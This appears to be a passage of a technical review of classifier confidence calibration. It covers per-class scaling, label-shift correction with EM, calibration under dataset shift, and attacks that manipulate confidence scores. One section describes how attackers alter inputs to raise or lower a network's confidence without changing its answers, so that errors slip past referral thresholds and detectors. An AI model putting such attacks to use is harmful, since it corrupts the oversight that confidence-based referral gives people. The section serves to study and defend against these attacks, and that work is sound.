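The correction raises the AUROC from 73% to 80%. If each referral carries a penalty of 0.1 and each error a penalty of 1, no threshold on the original scores brings the total penalty below 37, but a threshold of 0.9 on the corrected scores brings it to 32. The correction can do this because it uses the predicted class as well as the confidence.

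A separate scale and shift for each class can also make a correct ranking worse when these parameters are noisy. With 25 calibration examples per class, as in the ImageNet experiments, each shift has a standard error of at least 0.20, so the difference between two classes' shifts has a standard error of about 0.28. Two answers from different classes with true probabilities of 0.90 and 0.92 differ in log-odds by about 0.25. If they were ranked correctly before calibration, noise in the shifts alone would reverse their order about one time in five.

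This probably explains a negative result that Rabanser and Papernot cite from *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*. They report that vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration consistently lowered the AUROC for detecting errors, and they conclude that nobody should use these methods for selective classification. In their checklist for practitioners, they are more cautious and link the harm to large numbers of classes. Plain vector scaling overfits when there are many classes, so the result is a good reason to avoid it with a thousand classes and 25 examples of each. The result is much weaker evidence about ten classes with 500 examples each, or about vector scaling with a strong penalty.

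### Calibration methods that hide errors

The best-known evidence that calibration can harm error detection comes from Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each, with ordinary log loss and with several methods that other researchers had recommended for calibration, including label smoothing, mixup and focal loss. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. The table shows the AUROC of the 110-layer ResNet.

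| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 90.76% | 85.00% |
| Mixup | 86.93% | 84.03% |
| Label smoothing | 81.89% | 82.85% |
| Focal loss | 90.70% | 84.22% |

On CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the ECE from 4.14% to 2.97% but made errors considerably harder to detect. Label smoothing hurt error detection the most. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet showed the same general pattern.

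Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to the way these methods reduce overconfidence. The methods lower the confidence of all answers, including the right ones, which erases differences between easy and hard images. The confidences of right and wrong answers then overlap more. The ECE does not measure this overlap, since it is lowest when the share of right answers at each confidence level matches that level.

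Focal loss reduced the ECE on CIFAR-10 to 1.60%, a larger improvement than mixup's, while hardly changing the AUROC. Calibration can therefore improve without making confidence scores worse at ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones.

The choice of measure also matters. On CIFAR-100, mixup lowered a wide ResNet's AUROC from 87.75% to 87.47% but improved its AURC from 0.0520 to 0.0505. The mixup network probably made fewer errors overall, as it did in the group's later experiments, where its accuracy was 82.5%, against 80.8% without mixup. A user who wants few wrong answers at a given coverage would prefer the mixup network, even though its scores rank the answers slightly less well.

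All three methods change the network's weights, so their failures are weak evidence about corrections to a frozen network. Temperature scaling is a closer comparison. In the 2024 paper, Zhu and colleagues report its effect on AUROC for two temperatures, one fitted on validation data and the other chosen because it gave the best result on the test set.

| Network and dataset | No correction | Fitted temperature | Best temperature for the test set |
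|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.76% | 89.15% | 90.88% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.24% | 92.30% | 93.47% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.87% | 91.05% | 93.11% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 85.00% | 84.66% | 85.01% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 87.75% | 87.55% | 87.77% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 86.46% | 85.82% | 86.48% |

The fitted temperature lowered the AUROC by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. This drop is much smaller than the damage from label smoothing, but too large for swaps to be as rare as Rabanser and Papernot suggest. The last column shows that temperature scaling could raise the AUROC of these networks by at most 0.24 points, even when T was chosen using the test answers.

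Zhu and colleagues obtained larger gains with a different change to training. They looked for flat minima, which are sets of weights where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly. Their method averages the weights from several stages of training and also trains against small disturbances to them. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 90.76% to 93.76% and cut the ECE from 4.14% to 0.50%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 85.00% to 87.24% and the ECE fell from 15.71% to 3.41%. They also found that in ordinary training the AUROC declined in the last stages while accuracy was still improving, so the most accurate version of a network may not be the best at flagging its errors.

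### Five reasons for falling short of a perfect order

Rabanser and Papernot compare a real system with an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the network's overall accuracy is a, the ideal system's accuracy is 1 at any coverage c up to a, and a/c beyond that. They call the difference between the two systems' accuracies the selective classification gap. In the example with cats and dogs, a is about 0.81, so the ideal accuracy at 50% coverage is 100%. The gap there is 8.5 points with the original scores and 6 points with the corrected ones.

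They list five sources of the gap:

- The input may not determine the label, so that even the best possible classifier is sometimes wrong.
- The model may be too limited to find the best answer.
- The scores may put less reliable answers ahead of more reliable ones.
- A finite test set makes the measured gap uncertain.
- Training may stop short of the best weights, or the data may change after training.

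Correcting the scores can reduce only the ranking error, the third item. In the example, this error accounts for 2.5 of the 8.5 points if all answers at the same level are equally reliable. The other 6 points come from wrong answers that have the same class and confidence as right ones.

Rabanser and Papernot also state that the gap can't exceed the sum of five terms, one for each source, but this bound doesn't hold with the terms as they define them. Take a classifier that always predicts yes even though the chance of a yes is 0.3 for every input. At 30% coverage, the gap is 0.7, while their terms for label noise, model limits and ranking add up to only 0.3. The bound holds if the term for model limits measures how much less likely the classifier's answer is to be correct than the best answer, which here is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The five sources are still a sensible way to sort the causes of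 the gap, and their experiments do not rely on the formula.

To see which methods reduce the gap, they trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over five runs. Temperature scaling consistently improved the ECE but left the gap nearly unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which revises the labels of uncertain examples during training, improved both a little. Ensembles of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. The results were similar on CIFAR-10 and on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models.

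An ensemble can improve the order in which answers are ranked by confidence because it adds information. Suppose one network gives its answers for two photographs the same confidence, 0.9. If four other networks also give the first answer 0.9 but give the second only 0.5, the averages are 0.9 and 0.58, and the second answer looks doubtful. Using five networks takes five times as much training and computation as using one.

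### Results in favour of calibration

According to Rabanser and Papernot, a study of 523 ImageNet classifiers by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) found that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction, though they describe the gains as small.

Ao and colleagues tested a correction that is closer to vector scaling. For each class k, they measure the average confidence minus the accuracy, which is positive for overconfident classes and negative for underconfident ones. After dividing these differences by the largest, they use the result m_k to adjust a shared temperature:

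T_k = T · (1 + γ · m_k)

The correction divides the logit of class k by T_k. This is vector scaling without shifts, where a single number γ controls how far each T_k can differ from the shared temperature.

On a ResNet-50 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the method lowered the ECE from 3.77% to 1.05%, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.40%. Ao and colleagues then removed the most uncertain images, as if referring them to experts, and measured accuracy on the rest. Only their method and temperature scaling did better than the uncorrected network. Label smoothing had the highest accuracy with no referrals but fell behind once 5% of the images had been removed, in line with the results of Zhu and colleagues. The class-specific temperatures beat the shared one most clearly when 15 to 40% of the images were referred.

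The method was also applied to several ImageNet networks. Before the correction, a Swin transformer was the most accurate when no inputs were referred, but other networks overtook it when 15% were. After the correction, it kept its lead until 30% were referred. The results are encouraging for class-specific parameters, but they come from a few curves, with no AUROC values or repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

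Differences in method help explain why the studies disagree. Most of the methods that Zhu and colleagues found harmful retrain the network, whereas Ao and colleagues got their improvement with the network frozen. Ao and colleagues also ranked answers by entropy, which uses all the probabilities, while Zhu and colleagues used only the top probability. Changing the temperature can affect these two rankings differently.

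The direction of the correction may also matter. The CIFAR networks were overconfident, so temperature scaling shrank their logits, which gives low-scoring classes more influence on the confidence score. Many newer ImageNet networks are underconfident and need their logits enlarged. If the top class's lead over the runner-up is the better sign of an error, temperature scaling should help the ImageNet networks and harm the CIFAR ones. This is a conjecture, and the Tiny-ImageNet network does not easily fit it, because that network was overconfident and still improved with temperature scaling.

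A developer can check whether the correction helps a particular system flag its mistakes by plotting the accuracy–coverage curve on test data before and after applying it. If the correction improves calibration but makes the scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, the system can keep both sets of scores. It can rank answers by the original confidence, then convert that confidence into an estimated probability of being right with a single increasing function, such as a sigmoid fitted to whether each answer was right.

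### A score describes a group of cases

A perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.8 means that 80% of all answers with that score are right. It does not give the chance that one particular answer is right. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.8 to each of 100 photographs and gets 80 of them right. The score is calibrated if every photograph is equally ambiguous. It is also calibrated if 80 are clear and the network always gets them right, while 20 are taken against the light and it always gets them wrong.

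With a penalty of 0.1 per referral, Chow's rule refers all 100 photographs, for a total penalty of 10. If the photographs are equally ambiguous, no system can do better. If the backlit ones cause all the errors, a system that recognised them would refer only those 20, for a total penalty of 2. Zhu and colleagues use "grouping loss" for the error that comes from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. Grouping loss is part of the refinement error, and the rest of the refinement error is uncertainty that no classifier could remove.

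The confidence scores and labels alone cannot distinguish the two situations, because both situations produce 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. A second model that uses more than the score may be able to distinguish them. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict a ResNet-18's errors from its internal features and compared these predictions with the ResNet's own confidence. On CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, the small network's advantage grew considerably during training, with or without temperature scaling. The ResNet's features therefore contained information about its errors that its confidence lacked. On CIFAR-10 the advantage hardly changed, and for ensembles it stayed small on all three datasets. Their graphs show the change since the first pass through the training data, so the small network may already have had an advantage where the line is flat.

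A score can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups of people. If a diagnostic network's answers at 0.9 are right for 95% of younger patients and 70% of older ones, the average may still be 90%, but neither group gets a correct estimate. A scale and a shift for each diagnosis cannot fix this, because patients of different ages with the same scores receive the same correction. Rabanser and Papernot warn that abstaining can also affect groups unequally, if the system refers some people's cases far more often than others'. They recommend reporting the gap separately for each group and documenting what happens to the cases the system declines to answer.

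## Does the calibration survive changed data or an attacker?

A calibrated score is right on average for cases like those in the calibration set. If a hospital fits its scales and shifts on last year's scans, the corrected scores match last year's frequencies. The scales and shifts then stay fixed, so they may be wrong for this year's scans.

When Platt's formula is derived from two normal distributions, the scale and shift both depend on the means and variance of the scores, and the shift also includes the logarithm of the ratio of yes cases to no cases. If a disease becomes rarer and nothing else changes, only that logarithm changes, and the hospital can calculate its new value. A new scanner may change the means and variance, which would make both the scale and the shift wrong by an unknown amount. An attacker can change each image's score separately, so that no single scale and shift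 are right for all the images.

### When a class becomes rarer or more common

Label shift means that the class frequencies change while the inputs within each class look the same as before. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) gives the example of an outbreak, when more patients have the disease but it causes the same symptoms.

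Let π_k be the old frequency of class k, π'_k the new one, and f_k(x) the density of input x within the class. By Bayes' rule, the old probability of class k is proportional to π_k·f_k(x) and the new one to π'_k·f_k(x). Since f_k has not changed, the new probability follows from the old one, p_k:

new p_k = w_k·p_k / Σ_j w_j·p_j, where w_k = π'_k / π_k

Multiplying a softmax probability by w_k is the same as adding log w_k to its exponent. In vector scaling, the whole correction is therefore a change to the shifts:

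new b_k = b_k + log(π'_k / π_k)

Suppose a network was calibrated when half of the patients had a disease, and now only 10% do. The shift for "ill" changes by log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 and the shift for "healthy" by log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. A score of 0.5 becomes

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 1.8 × 0.5) = 0.1

Counting patients gives the same result. Among 200 patients in the original data with a score of 0.5, 100 were ill and 100 healthy. In new data with the same total number of patients, the ill group is a fifth as large and the healthy group 1.8 times as large, so 20 ill and 180 healthy patients have that score.

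High scores also change, from 0.9 to 0.50 and from 0.99 to 0.92. If the hospital kept the old shifts and accepted every "ill" diagnosis that scored at least 0.9, half of those that scored exactly 0.9 would be wrong.

A separate sigmoid needs a slightly different correction, because it compares one class with all the others together. Its shift changes by the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old odds, here log((1/9)/1) = −2.20. This correction is exact only if the other classes keep their relative proportions. If dogs replace many of the cats in a set of photographs while foxes stay as common as before, the fox score will be too high for many pictures, because dogs look more like foxes than cats do. Vector scaling can correct for this because it has separate shifts for dogs and cats.

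The correction fails if the examples within a class change. For example, a screening programme may find a disease at an earlier stage, so that cases are both rarer and harder to see.

### Estimating the new frequencies without labels

Often nobody knows the new class frequencies. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed estimating them from unlabelled cases with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts with the old frequencies as its estimate. It then corrects every score using the current estimate, takes the average corrected score of each class as its new frequency, and repeats these two steps until the frequencies stop changing.

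Suppose a classifier gives each patient a score of either 0.8 or 0.2 for a disease, and was calibrated when half of the patients were ill. Among new patients, 26% score 0.8 and 74% score 0.2, so the average score is 0.356, which is the first estimate of the fraction who are ill. Correcting the original scores for this fraction turns them into 0.69 and 0.12, which average 0.269. Correcting the original scores again, now for 0.269, gives an average of 0.217, and with further rounds the estimate eventually settles at 0.10. By then, 0.8 has become 0.31 and 0.2 has become 0.03.

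Alexandari and colleagues prove that this procedure cannot get stuck at a false solution. It assumes calibrated scores, so they tested which calibration method works best with it. One of their datasets contains photographs of retinas graded from healthy to severe diabetic damage, 73% of them healthy. They fitted each calibration method on up to 1,500 photographs, changed the share of healthy ones in the test data to 50% or 90%, and let EM adapt the predictions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 1,500 calibration photographs. The "old frequencies" are the class frequencies EM starts from, calculated from either the average scores on the calibration set or its labels.

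| Correction before EM | 50% healthy, old frequencies from scores | 50% healthy, from labels | 90% healthy, from scores | 90% healthy, from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.2 | −3.4 | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| Temperature scaling | +2.7 | −65.3 | +2.1 | −91.8 |
| A scale per class, no shifts | +4.2 | −4.6 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
| One temperature, a shift per class | +4.6 | +4.6 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| Vector scaling | +4.6 | +4.6 | +3.7 | +3.7 |

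The collapse under temperature scaling happens because the method has no shift for each class. Without these shifts, a class's average score can differ from its frequency even on the calibration data. EM treats the difference as a change in frequency and corrects for it, which increases the error in the next round. Taking the old frequencies from the average scores prevents this. With a shift for each class, the average scores match the class frequencies on the calibration data, so using either as the old frequencies gives the same result.

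The shifts also provide nearly all the benefit of vector scaling here, since a single temperature with a shift for each class did just as well with K + 1 parameters instead of 2K.

On CIFAR-10, vector scaling made the estimated frequencies much more accurate than temperature scaling did. With 8,000 images and an extreme change in frequencies, the typical squared error of the weights w_k was 0.0002 with vector scaling and 0.0069 with temperature scaling. The gain in classification accuracy was only slightly larger, at 5.8 points compared with 5.5. On CIFAR-100, with mild changes and 10,000 images, EM had a higher error than a method based on the network's confusions between classes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still describes EM with calibrated scores as a strong choice.

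### When the inputs change

Blur, a new camera or a different hospital changes the inputs themselves. In the earlier example, yes and no cases had average scores of 2 and −2, with a variance of 4. The right scale was 1, so a score of 3 meant a probability of 0.95. If blur moves the averages to 1 and −1 without changing the variance, the right scale falls to 0.5 and a score of 3 means a probability of only 0.82, but the old correction still gives 0.95.

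In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of methods on changed data. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. The table shows the median ECE across the distorted versions and the 75th percentile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

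| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped, because these networks were already overconfident and the distortions made them more so. But a temperature fitted on clean photographs was too low for distorted ones. The ensembles stayed better calibrated, probably because separately trained networks disagree more on unfamiliar images, which lowers their average confidence. Most of the gain came from the first five networks. Doubling the filters in a single network brought no such improvement.

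In a third test, Ovadia and colleagues had a network predict clicks on online advertisements and replaced some of the input categories with random ones. Temperature scaling gave a median ECE of 0.113, worse than the 0.097 without any correction. A likely explanation is that the network was slightly underconfident on the original data, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence before the data became harder.

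### Losing a useful margin

Many recent image networks are underconfident on ordinary photographs, so the same problem now affects image classification. Hekler and colleagues tested three of these newer networks and three older ones on 97 altered versions of ImageNet. They made 95 of these by applying 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. The other two, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, contain real photographs. ImageNet-V2 was collected later using the original procedure, and ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 gets wrong.

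As the corruption became more severe, ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones, even though the newer ones became less accurate. On ImageNet-V2, the newer networks' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original photographs, and the older networks' was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

Hekler and colleagues then corrected the networks with four post-hoc methods, all fitted on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The corrections improved the newer networks' calibration at severities 1 and 2, but the benefit disappeared as the corruption got worse. For EVA, one of the newer networks, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, compared with no correction.

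An example with invented numbers shows how a good correction can do this.

| | Clean photographs | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 66% |
| Confidence without correction | 77% | 64% |
| Confidence after correction | 86% | 75% |

Before the data is corrupted, the uncorrected network is 9 points underconfident. Corruption lowers its accuracy by 20 points but its confidence by only 13, so it ends up almost calibrated, with about 2 points of underconfidence left. The correction had already removed the underconfidence, so the corrected network becomes 9 points overconfident on the corrupted data.

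The uncorrected network is therefore well calibrated on corrupted photographs only because two errors happen to offset each other, and how well they do so depends on how much the data change. The networks also differed in how much change it took for correction to become harmful. Correction already worsened EVA's calibration on ImageNet-V2, while it improved ConvNeXt's there and worsened it only on ImageNet-A. The older ResNet and vision transformer benefited from correction on both datasets. Even after correction, the newer networks had a lower ECE than the older ones under severe corruption.

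The margin also disappeared when the networks were adapted to skin images. When those images were corrupted in 15 different ways, the ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including the newer ones. Hekler and colleagues conclude that pretraining on large amounts of similar data, rather than their design, protects the newer networks on ImageNet.

None of the four corrections had a separate scale and shift for each class, so the study is only indirect evidence about vector scaling. It does suggest that flexibility helps less as images become more corrupted. The two more flexible methods did best on clean photographs, but their lead shrank as the corruption grew, and for the vision transformer at severity 5 they did worse than temperature scaling. A per-class shift that corrects a network's bias on clean photographs of foxes may be unrelated to its errors on blurred ones.

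Fitting the correction on harder data is one way to keep a margin. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on eight tasks with naturally occurring changes. The most robust post-hoc corrections were fitted partly on a few images unrelated to the task. Such images probably make the correction more cautious, because the network should not be confident about any of them. Recent methods designed for changed data did not necessarily beat simpler ones. Better calibration on changed data often came with worse calibration on the original data.

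### Inputs from no known class

A classifier of cats, dogs and foxes may receive a photograph of a washing machine. Softmax still divides a total probability of 1 among the three classes, so if their logits are 4, 1 and 0 respectively, it assigns a probability of 94% to cat.

Large logits are fairly common on strange inputs. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, such as textures and shapes. Training sets the weights so that the features of cats, dogs and foxes lead to the right answer, but it doesn't limit the logits for other combinations of features. If every feature doubles, the differences between logits also double (apart from any constants in the sum), and the confidence rises.

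Scales and shifts cannot correct the scores for an object outside the known classes, such as a washing machine. Every calibration example belongs to a known class, so the fit contains no information about washing machines, and a washing machine with the same logits as a cat receives the same corrected scores. Separate sigmoids can at least give every class a low score, but nothing guarantees that they will.

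Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and showed them letters, and most methods gave confident answers. In a harder test, networks trained to recognise ten groups of bacteria from their DNA received a mixture of sequences from those groups and from 60 other groups. Even with the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right, whereas at least 90% would have been right if the confidence had been calibrated. The 65% figure depends on the share of unknown bacteria in the mixture.

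### When someone alters the confidence on purpose

An attacker who can make small changes to an input can sometimes change a network's confidence without changing its answer, so checking accuracy would not detect the attack. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied four kinds of these attacks. The first lowers the confidence of every answer and the second raises it. The third lowers it for right answers and raises it for wrong ones, and the fourth gives each answer a random confidence. The table shows the ECE on CIFAR-100 photographs and on German traffic signs.

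| Attack | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.019 |
| Lower confidence | 0.540 | 0.572 | 0.396 |
| Raise confidence | 0.124 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| Lower if right, raise if wrong | 0.606 | 0.616 | 0.419 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.549 | 0.399 |

Raising confidence may be the worst of the four for a system that refers doubtful cases to people, although it seems almost harmless by this measure. On CIFAR-100, it raised the ResNet's average confidence to 0.996, so no more than about 4% of the answers can have a confidence below 0.9. The network gets 12% of its answers wrong, so at least two thirds of the errors would pass a threshold of 0.9. The ECE is low only because most of the answers are right. Lowering confidence instead sends people many cases that the network could have answered.

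For the vision transformer, raising confidence even reduced the ECE, because the network had been underconfident. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports the opposite case in language models that state their confidence in words. Attacks that lowered the confidence of Llama-3 70B could appear to improve its ECE, probably because the model was overconfident. A stable or falling ECE therefore doesn't rule out tampering with the inputs.

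Attacks that change only the confidence are also hard to detect. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors of altered inputs, and in most comparisons the detectors did worse on these attacks than on attacks that change the answer. On CIFAR-100, one detector's AUROC fell from 100% to 71% when the attack only lowered confidence.

### How far defences help

Post-hoc calibration offers little protection because its only input is the logits, which the attacker has already changed. Obadinma and colleagues measured the ECE of a ResNet-50 under the third attack, with several defences.

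| Defence | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE before attack, CIFAR-100 | ECE under attack, CIFAR-100 | ECE under attack, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 88% | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.396 |
| Splines | 88% | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.129 |
| Adversarial training | 79% | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.160 |
| Adversarial training on confidence attacks | 84% | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.324 |
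| Compression scaling | 88% | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.097 |

Adversarial training means training the network on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. It helped, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy by 9 points and still left an ECE above 0.4. Training on attacks that specifically target confidence lowered accuracy less but also gave less protection.

Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling for this purpose. It moves low confidences into a higher and narrower range. The method assumes that few inputs warrant low confidence from an accurate network, so most low scores under attack are false. This lowers the ECE, but it also raises the confidence of answers that really are doubtful, so fewer of them will fall below a fixed threshold for referral. It does nothing about wrong answers whose confidence the attacker has already raised.

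Averaging the predictions of two different networks gave partial protection. An attack designed to lower a vision transformer's confidence raised the transformer's ECE to 0.572, but when its predictions were averaged with a ResNet's, the ECE rose only to 0.091. The confidence of the averaged predictions still fell from 0.92 to 0.71, and the attacker had not tried to fool the ResNet.

Results like these apply only to the attacks that were tried. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* warns that detectors that work against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them. A certificate avoids this problem by giving an upper limit on the damage from any change below a certain size. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) calculates how far each confidence can move and which answers are certain to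 stay right, and combines these into a worst-case calibration error. It also shows that attackers can badly damage the confidence of networks trained to stay accurate under attack. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports a similar weakness in an adversarially trained model when attacks targeted the uncertainty of its predictions.

*CalCErt* (2026) applies certificates to medical images. It estimates how quickly the confidence can change near each image. If the confidence can change by at most 0.5 for each unit of change in the image, and the attacker can change the image by 0.1 units, a score of 0.92 must stay between 0.87 and 0.97. *CalCErt* combines these ranges with the measured calibration error and an allowance for chance to get a limit for each confidence bin. The limits were tight enough to be informative across 220 combinations of task, network and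 type of change. However, they depend on an accurate estimate of the rate of change, and they do not cover larger changes to the image.

Newer kinds of model have the same weakness. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends attacks on calibration to networks that classify graphs, such as linked accounts or documents, and notes that existing corrections for these networks assume unaltered data. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. An attacker with access to the model's internals could reverse the meaning of its confidence without changing any answer. Checking the answers with a separate model helped only if the attacker could not also reach that model. Compressing the image first, in a step outside the attacker's control, reduced the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by between a quarter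 and two thirds.

### What monitoring and refitting can repair

Operators can watch for changed data without labels. If the average score for a disease was 0.10 on the calibration set and is 0.16 over the next 10,000 patients, something has changed. The cause may be an outbreak, or a new scanner that makes healthy tissue look diseased, and operators can't tell which from the average alone. EM would estimate a higher disease rate in both cases, and if the scanner is the cause, correcting for that rate would make the scores worse.

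A few labels can show whether the calibration still holds, provided they come from a random sample of all cases. Hospitals often obtain a firm diagnosis only for the cases that the system refers. Those all have low confidence, so checking them would not reveal confident mistakes. With 100 randomly chosen answers at a confidence of about 0.9, chance moves the observed accuracy by about 3 percentage points, so a fall to 80% would be noticeable.

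The amount of new data limits how much of the correction one can refit. With 20 classes and 200 new labels, noise adds about 0.1 to the log loss for vector scaling and 0.0025 for a single temperature. If only the class frequencies have changed, the existing scales remain valid, and each shift changes by the logarithm of the class's new frequency divided by its old one. If the inputs have changed, refitting one scale and one shift for all classes is a reasonable start. The bird sound classifiers tested by Schwinger and colleagues needed a refit like this on local data because they were trained mainly on recordings aimed at a single bird, but the microphones in use pick up sound from every direction.

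Refitting works less well on mixed data, such as scans from an old and a new scanner, because a single refit can be accurate on average but wrong for each scanner. Fitting a separate correction for each scanner solves this, as long as the system records which scanner produced each image.

Refitting cannot restore information that is missing from the scores. If blur makes two diseases look alike, a new scale and shift can lower the confidence to the right level, but they cannot tell the diseases apart. For changed data, Rabanser and Papernot therefore recommend more robust training. The same limit applies to a random confidence attack. When confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right, the best correction gives every answer a confidence equal to the network's overall accuracy, which is calibrated but useless for finding mistakes. An attacker can also change tactics after each refit,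 so the remedy for attacks is to control who can alter the inputs.
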